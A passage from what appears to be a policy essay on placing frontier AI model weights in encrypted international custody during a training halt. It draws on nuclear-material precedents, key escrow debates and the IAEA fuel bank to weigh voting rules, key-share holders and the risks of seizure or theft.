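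Any Maoist commander with a key could have emptied a container in minutes. None is known to have done so, though the arrangement went through several political crises. The Maoist leader became prime minister in 2008 and resigned the next year in a dispute over dismissing the army chief. The UN mission left in January 2011, before the two sides had agreed what to do with the fighters, and a committee of Nepal's own parties took over the monitoring. The Maoists gave that committee the keys in September 2011, days after another Maoist leader became prime minister. In April 2012 the army took control of the camps and the weapons. About 1,400 former fighters eventually joined the army, and most of the rest accepted cash and went home.

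The peace lasted even though nobody could be sure that the containers held all the Maoists' weapons. The UN registered 3,475 weapons and verified 19,602 fighters, which is fewer than one weapon for every five fighters. Critics suspected the Maoists of hiding the rest, but in a video that leaked in 2009, the Maoist leader boasted of having inflated the number of fighters, which would also explain the ratio.

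### Why the weakest lock held

Nepal's Maoists left their weapons alone because they had more to gain from politics than from fighting. They had fought the army to a stalemate and could not expect to win with a few thousand guns, while elections had made them the largest party in the assembly. North Korea, by contrast, saw its deal with the United States falling apart, and the Croatian Serbs were under attack. Stronger physical protection doesn't explain Nepal's success, because Nepal had the weakest of the four. Location doesn't explain it either, because in every case the interested party controlled the ground where the store was.

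Nepal is only one success, though, and taking back a container of rifles would not have changed the balance of power there. North Korea's fuel rods gave it material for its first bombs. A frontier model under a training halt would be more like the rods, since recovering it could put a state ahead of everyone else. Custody of weights therefore can't count on the restraint that worked in Nepal, especially if relations between the main powers get worse.

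Moving the material abroad gives better protection when an agreement breaks down. In December 2015, under its nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. Iran could not recover the shipped uranium by cutting a seal, so it had to enrich more, which took years and which inspectors could measure as it happened.

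Weights are much easier to move than uranium, so there is little practical reason to store a model in its depositor's own country. If the encrypted drives were kept abroad, the depositor would have to attack or bribe another state to get at them. The depositor might object that the host could seize the drives, but the host would face the same encryption.

### A host that seizes the drives

Breaking the seals gave North Korea plutonium, and breaking the locks gave Serb forces in Croatia working tanks. A state that stormed a vault of encrypted weights would get only data that looks like random noise. If decryption takes five of seven key shares and the host holds one, the host would still need four more from other countries. The second lock in Croatia failed because soldiers could break down the door it secured, whereas encryption protects the file itself, wherever the drive goes.

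The nearest precedent is the arsenal of about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads that Ukraine inherited when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine gave up the warheads in return for security assurances, compensation and fuel for its power stations, and the last of them left in 1996. The codes helped keep Ukraine from using the weapons immediately, but they were weaker than encryption because Ukrainian engineers, given time, might have bypassed them or built new weapons from the material inside.

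Iran's long gap in inspections would also have been much less alarming if the tunnels at Isfahan had held encrypted drives and the key shares had been safe in seven capitals. Inspectors still would not know where the drives were after 17 months, but the drives would be unreadable without the key shares.

Even without the key, a host can destroy the drives or threaten to, which gives it leverage over several countries if the vault holds the only copies of their models. A second vault in a rival country removes that leverage. If the states also encrypt each vault's copy under a different key, the keyholders can destroy their shares of the first vault's key as soon as somebody seizes it, without affecting the other copy. They would have little reason to hesitate, since they would lose only a backup. The IAEA had no such option in 2002, because it could not remotely make the plutonium in the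 pond useless.

### A host that also gets the shares

The holders have to act before the host collects a fifth share. North Korea needed months to turn its fuel rods into plutonium and almost four years to test a bomb, which left time for diplomacy, even though it failed. A state with suitable chips could run a decrypted model within hours. The IAEA's board passed its resolution 16 days after the first seal was cut, and a condemnation that slow would come after the model was already in use.

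If each government kept its share with a representative at the custodian's headquarters, the host's soldiers could take the drives and all seven shares in one morning. Each government should therefore keep its share in its own country, and no single alliance should hold five of the seven.

The treaty should also say in advance when the holders must destroy their shares, since a vote could take weeks. Suppose there is only one vault, so that destroying the shares would delete the model, and the holders want to wait as long as they safely can. The last safe time to act is when a third share goes missing. If the host has seized the drives and three of the seven shares, the remaining holders can still make the file unreadable by destroying three of the other four, even if the fourth holder is secretly on the host's side. If they wait until the host has four shares, all three remaining holders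 must destroy theirs, and one traitor or one slow government is enough to give the host the model.

A saboteur could exploit an automatic rule of this kind to delete a rival's model, by staging a raid on the vault and faking the loss of a few shares. With two vaults and two keys, a false alarm destroys a backup instead of the model, which is the best argument for paying for the second vault.

### A depositor that asks for its model back

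A state might give notice and ask for its deposit back. Finke's draft suggests a wait of four months, and MIRI's suggests twelve. Neither draft covers stored weights, so a custody treaty would have to specify whether and when the depositor gets its model back.

North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a notice period can fail. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal with one day left, and argued in January 2003 that it needed to wait only that remaining day. A treaty on weights should state that suspending a notice cancels it, so that a state that later decides to withdraw must give the full notice again. It should also make the custodian's authority independent of any side deal, because North Korea cited the end of the Agreed Framework as its reason for dismissing the inspectors.

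Key shares can enforce a notice period, which seals can't. The depositor can't decrypt the model until enough holders cooperate. If the depositor holds a share, the other six holders can issue new shares among themselves and exclude the depositor. The holders can return the encrypted drives early and hand over the shares on the last day, which gives them the whole period to negotiate, prepare or arrange to take back their own models.

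But holders that can delay a return can also refuse it. Five of them have to agree to the return, and some will be rivals that want the depositor to stay weak. A depositor that expects a refusal will be tempted to keep a hidden copy, so making the vault harder to reopen also makes cheating more attractive. Guaranteeing the return reduces that temptation, but it also makes custody a pause that any member can end.

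Returning every state's model on the same day would prevent one state from having its model back while the others did not. Nepal kept a similar balance by having its army store as many weapons as the Maoists did. But the state with the best model would still regain its lead, so weaker states might prefer a rule that destroys all the shares when any state leaves. The leading state would probably refuse to sign an agreement with that rule.

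A request for return also reveals little about whether the depositor was honest. A state that gave up every copy needs its model back, but a state that kept one has a reason to ask too. Once it lawfully recovers the model, it can run its hidden copy openly, because nobody can tell that copy from the returned one.

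## Does custody only move the trust to the custodian?

Key holders could refuse to return a model, or agree to open a vault that is supposed to stay shut. Deletion leaves nobody with either power. Supporters of custody therefore have to explain why states that distrust the depositor should trust a custodian instead.

The table compares four arrangements. In the third, the depositor keeps the drives and the key on its own territory, and other states rely on their seals to reveal any opening.

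| Arrangement | What other states have to trust | What the depositor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to delete | The depositor to delete every copy | Nobody |
| Witnessed deletion | The depositor to declare every copy | Inspectors not to copy the weights while they watch |
| Storage at home under foreign seals | The depositor to declare every copy and leave the seals alone | Inspectors not to steal the weights or reveal where they are |
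| International storage with divided keys | The depositor to declare every copy, and enough key holders to refuse an improper opening | Enough key holders to keep their shares safe, refuse improper requests and return the model when the treaty says so |

In all four arrangements, the other states have to trust the depositor not to have a hidden copy, so custody doesn't move this trust to anyone.

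For the declared copy, the answer depends on the alternative. If the copy would otherwise be stored at home, custody moves the trust from the depositor, which wants its model back, to other states, some of which would rather it stayed sealed. Witnessed deletion would end the need for trust once the drive was destroyed, so choosing custody instead means relying on people to behave well for the next thirty years.

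### What could go wrong with a custodian

A custodian is an organisation with staff, a budget and a director, and a hostile state could work on any of them.

A neutral host and an international staff guarantee very little, because spies have exploited both before. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used the UN commission inspecting Iraq's weapons as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. For decades, more than 100 governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. Journalists showed in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened the encryption in many of its machines.

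Governments can also pressure a custodian openly. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, who headed the international body that inspects chemical weapons, before his term ended. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Under the MIRI draft treaty, the Executive Council can recall the head of the technical body, and the Council's members pay the body's regular budget. The Council starts with only the United States and China and needs consensus to adopt a budget, so either country could leave the body short of money.

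The governments that are supposed to supervise a custodian may not do it well. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, criticised the agency's preparations for a nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan, a project that involved the largest purchase in IAEA history. He wrote that the agency's staff had not given its board detailed financial plans and had cited confidentiality when questioned, and that neither the board nor the donors had insisted on answers (Rauf 2015).

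Custody would also gather the most dangerous models of several companies in one place. Gekker and colleagues write that AI companies already face threats from states that no company can handle alone. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter such theft and sabotage as the top priority. A vault with ten leading models would be a better target than one company. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues creates a similar collection, because its technical body can request the final version of any newly monitored model. Article IV says only that the body will "maintain robust security practices" to protect these files.

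Encryption reduces this danger, since the vault holds only unreadable files. Even if each model had its own key, each state would probably keep all its key shares in one safe, so a thief who emptied five safes could open every model. Still, the weights would be much less exposed than they are now, when developers load readable copies onto thousands of chips.

### The case against escrowed keys

Cryptographers have argued about a similar kind of custodian for three decades. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while locking investigators out, and few people bought phones with the chip.

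*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 1997) is the best-known critique of key escrow. American officials wanted to be able to obtain the keys to almost everything people encrypted, within two hours, at any time of day and without the user's knowledge. The critics replied that such a system would have to protect a vast number of keys while answering requests from thousands of police agencies, and that nobody knew how to run such a complex system securely. It would also create new targets for thieves and new opportunities for corrupt insiders.

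When the FBI renewed its demands for access, most of the same group responded with *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson et al., 2015). They pointed out that modern messaging systems delete keys soon after use, so a thief who later steals keys can't read earlier messages. Keeping keys for investigators would undo that protection. They also asked which governments should get access to a product that people use worldwide.

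Much of this argument depends on speed and scale. A vault for weights might have a few dozen keys and open once in several years, and its holders could take weeks over each request. The depositor would also know about every lawful opening. *Keys Under Doormats* notes that engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline and divide them among several holders, but that the police need for quick access makes this impractical. Sealed custody can use both precautions because its holders can take their time.

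Any key that somebody keeps can leak, and this objection applies to custody as much as to escrow. For private messages, the alternative to escrow is that no outsider ever holds a key that could leak. The equivalent for weights is deletion. The objection therefore gives states a good reason to prefer deletion to custody, but it is a poor argument for leaving a model with its developer, who already has readable copies.

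The other objections could apply again if the holders opened the vault more often. Accident investigators might ask first, then safety researchers, then companies with a promising medical use. Holders who received a request every week would want to keep their shares close at hand and have a quick procedure for using them. The treaty could prevent this by limiting the number of openings per year.

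### When rivals hold the shares

If one organisation held the whole key, states would have to trust its director, its staff and every future government of its host country. Dividing the key among rivals removes that requirement. If opening the vault takes five of seven key shares, any three holders can keep it shut by refusing, whatever their motives.

Suppose the United States and two allies hold three shares, China and two of its partners hold three, and a neutral country holds the last. Either group can get at most four shares, even with the neutral country's help, so opening the vault takes at least one holder from each side. China doesn't have to believe the Americans are honest, because it can rely on its own share and those of its partners. The United States can do the same. Each side therefore relies on states that it chose and that share its interests, rather than moving its trust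 to a custodian.

Divided keys are meant to stop one side from cheating the other, so they work only while Washington or Beijing still wants the halt. If both decided to end it, they could open the vault together, and other countries that still wanted the halt could not stop them.

States might also collude because none of them has a leading model. Suppose the United States and China hold one share each and five countries without leading models hold the rest. Those five could open an American model without either superpower's share, and each would gain something it could not build itself. They might agree on this even if they were rivals on every other subject. Negotiators should therefore ask what each possible holder would gain from opening a model, as well as which side it is on.

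Opposed interests among the custodians also do not prevent theft. An intelligence service that steals five shares does not need to persuade the five governments that held them.

### One request under three voting rules

Suppose an electricity grid fails and several hundred people die. An American model that is now in the vault had been controlling part of the grid, and the United States asks the holders to open the vault for a week of supervised tests. France, Japan, Brazil and Switzerland agree, India abstains and China votes against.

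If the treaty requires unanimity, the model stays sealed and investigators have only the logs to work with. If any five of seven can open the vault, the five supporters bring their shares and the tests go ahead. If Switzerland also abstains, the request fails under both rules. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the holder does not bring its share.

A third rule would require five shares, including those of the United States and China. China could then block the tests by refusing, even if the other six holders agreed.

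The table shows the trade-off with illustrative numbers. Each holder has a 90% chance of agreeing to a justified request and a 20% chance of agreeing to an improper one. In the last column, four holders, including the United States but not China, always vote together.

| Shares required | Justified request succeeds | Improper request succeeds | Improper request succeeds with a bloc of four |
|---|---|---|---|
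| All seven | 48% | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Five, including the US and China | 80% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Any five | 97% | 0.5% | 10% |

Requiring all holders to agree blocks more than half of justified requests. Letting any five holders open the vault fixes that, but protection against improper requests then depends heavily on the holders' independence. If four of them act as a bloc, an improper opening becomes about twenty times as likely.

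The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on vetoes. It requires consensus in the Executive Council for any proactive decision and lets each member veto decisions by the technical body. The Council can admit more members, each of which would also get a veto. Large permitted training runs need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Under a treaty meant to stop dangerous training, a deadlock over training is safe because nobody trains. A deadlock over opening the vault is similarly safe because the vault stays shut. But a custodian also has to pay its guards, replace lost key shares and move the drives if war threatens the host country. If one state could veto these tasks, it could slowly ruin the vault. The treaty should therefore make the vault hard to open but let a simple majority approve its upkeep.

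Emergency powers also need to distinguish between securing the weights and releasing them. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can immediately change some limits, such as the training thresholds, if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This rule would work for an order to move the drives or replace the key shares, but not for an order to release a model, because the Council could not recall weights that somebody had already copied.

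If the treaty allowed no vetoes, it might never be signed. *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, a 1997 overview of attempts at international control, traces them back to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage dangerous nuclear activities. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union objected to this, among other things, and the plan failed. The United States and China would probably each demand a veto over a vault that held their best models.

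### Ownership, insurance and immunity

The IAEA's fuel bank is a working example of how to protect an international deposit in a host country. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in 60 steel cylinders at a metallurgical plant in Öskemen, Kazakhstan. That is typically enough for one full load of fuel for a large power reactor, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. Countries can buy from the bank if their normal supply fails.

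The host agreement, set out in Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), gives the IAEA legal ownership of the uranium and protects the agency's property from search, confiscation and expropriation, wherever it is and whoever holds it. The IAEA may add its own locks and seals. Kazakhstan provides the guards and covers most of the running costs of storage, while the IAEA pays one euro a year in rent. A panel of three arbitrators settles any dispute the two sides can't resolve themselves.

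Outsiders normally need the IAEA director general's consent to enter. The agreement makes exceptions for Kazakh safety regulators, for the plant operator's agreed duties, and for actual or threatened emergencies. The operator has to record these visits and report them to the agency. A host could abuse the emergency exception by declaring a threat to get into a vault. Uranium stores need that exception because the compound inside the cylinders can release toxic gas if it leaks. Encrypted drives pose no such danger, so a treaty on weights could leave it out. If there were a second vault elsewhere, the custodian could refuse entry even during a fire.

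The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 and runs for ten years. It renews automatically unless either side objects at least a year before the term ends. Either side can also end it with a year's notice if the other seriously breaches it. If Kazakhstan is at fault, it must pay to move the uranium abroad. A vault for weights would need similar rules, though moving a few drives would cost very little.

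Ownership is harder to settle for weights than for uranium. The IAEA bought its uranium, but a company that deposits a model will want to keep legal title. Forethought's plan for a joint AI project avoids this conflict because the project would own the models it develops. For existing models, the depositor could keep title while the custodian had the sole right to possess the drives. The treaty would then have to stop national courts from ordering the return of the drives. Otherwise, a bankrupt company's creditors could claim the model as an asset.

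Insurance would not work well either. Kazakhstan and the IAEA must each insure against harm caused by their own people, while an international convention covers nuclear damage. But if a fire destroyed the only sealed copy of a model, a depositor bound by a halt could not legally retrain it, even if an insurer paid the cost of training it.

If a sealed model leaked onto the internet, the parties might never establish who was responsible. The file could have come from the vault, from a copy the depositor had hidden or from a theft before the deposit, and all three copies would be identical. A cheating depositor could therefore blame the custodian, an excuse it would not have under deletion. The encrypting machine could reduce this problem by making tiny random changes to the deposited weights, which would mark the vault's copy without noticeably affecting the model. However, a thief who suspected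 a mark could obscure it with more random changes, and no test of such a mark for a vault has turned up.

Immunity for stored data also has a precedent. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed that Estonia could keep copies of important government databases, including its population and land registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg. Estonia calls this its data embassy. Luxembourg treats the Estonian premises as inviolable, much like an embassy, so its officials can't search them or seize the data.

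These immunities work as long as the host respects the law. They would stop a Kazakh court or a Luxembourg tax inspector, but not an army.

### What states have been willing to deposit

The fuel bank took a long time to set up, although it required very little of its members. The Nuclear Threat Initiative offered the first $50 million in 2006, and the last uranium arrived in December 2019. Negotiations with Kazakhstan alone took nearly three and a half years, which Rauf blames on inexperience on both sides and on the IAEA's demands. Donors pledged $150 million to cover set-up and expected running costs until 2036. The IAEA bought the uranium from French and Kazakh companies with donated money, so no government had to give up fuel it wanted to keep.

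Even so, developing countries suspected that the bank was meant to stop them from enriching uranium themselves. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* reports that the IAEA had to promise that countries could use the bank without giving up their right to enrich. In 2010 the board approved the bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. A treaty on weights could not make a similar promise, because its purpose is to have models given up.

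The fuel bank is also designed to make withdrawals easy. The IAEA says its director general decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the board informed. The applicant must have lost its supply because of exceptional circumstances and be unable to buy fuel elsewhere. It must accept inspections of all its nuclear material, and the latest IAEA report must have found no diversion. The board must not be considering any problem with the applicant's safeguards record. The applicant pays the full cost of restocking the bank.

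Some supplier states wanted to approve each delivery of their uranium, but the IAEA's staff objected that nobody could rely on a bank with such vetoes. Depositors of weights would have the opposite worry, that someone might open their model without them.

Russia has a separate reserve of 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk in Siberia. According to the IAEA, its director general would ask Russia to deliver the fuel if a country qualifies. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* explains that the board does not have to approve each case. But Russia still holds the uranium, so a buyer has to trust Russia to deliver it. In this respect the reserve is more like storage at home than international custody.

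A closer precedent for giving up something valuable has been in the IAEA's Statute since the 1950s. The IAEA says the drafters included Article XII.A.5 because they foresaw growing stocks of plutonium. Under the arrangements the article covers, the agency can require states to deposit plutonium they do not need for peaceful purposes, though it has never used this power. It must return the material promptly when they have a peaceful use for it.

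In December 1978 the IAEA convened experts to design a working system for international plutonium storage. According to de Montmollin's *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (1983), they spent three years on a single plan. Then a group of developing countries proposed a looser scheme, and three other countries responded with a stricter one. The experts sent all three versions to the board without recommending any of them. Turrentine, an American arms control official, concluded in *International Plutonium Storage* (1983) that the remaining problem was to make storage attractive to the countries that had the plutonium.

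In 1997, nine countries with civil plutonium agreed on guidelines for publishing their holdings each year, but they were unwilling to place the plutonium in international custody. Leading AI models would probably be harder to bring into custody, because their owners can earn money from them immediately, while much of the world's civil plutonium sits unused.

Estonia sent copies of valuable databases abroad, but it kept the originals at home and retained full control of the copies. It wanted a backup in case of an attack, and chose an ally in the European Union and NATO to host it. Custody of model weights would instead require a depositor to give up its working copies and let rivals decide when it could have the model back.

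Iran came closer to such a sacrifice in 2015, when it shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia in return for sanctions relief. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal* reported in June 2026 that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible custodian for Iran's current stockpile.
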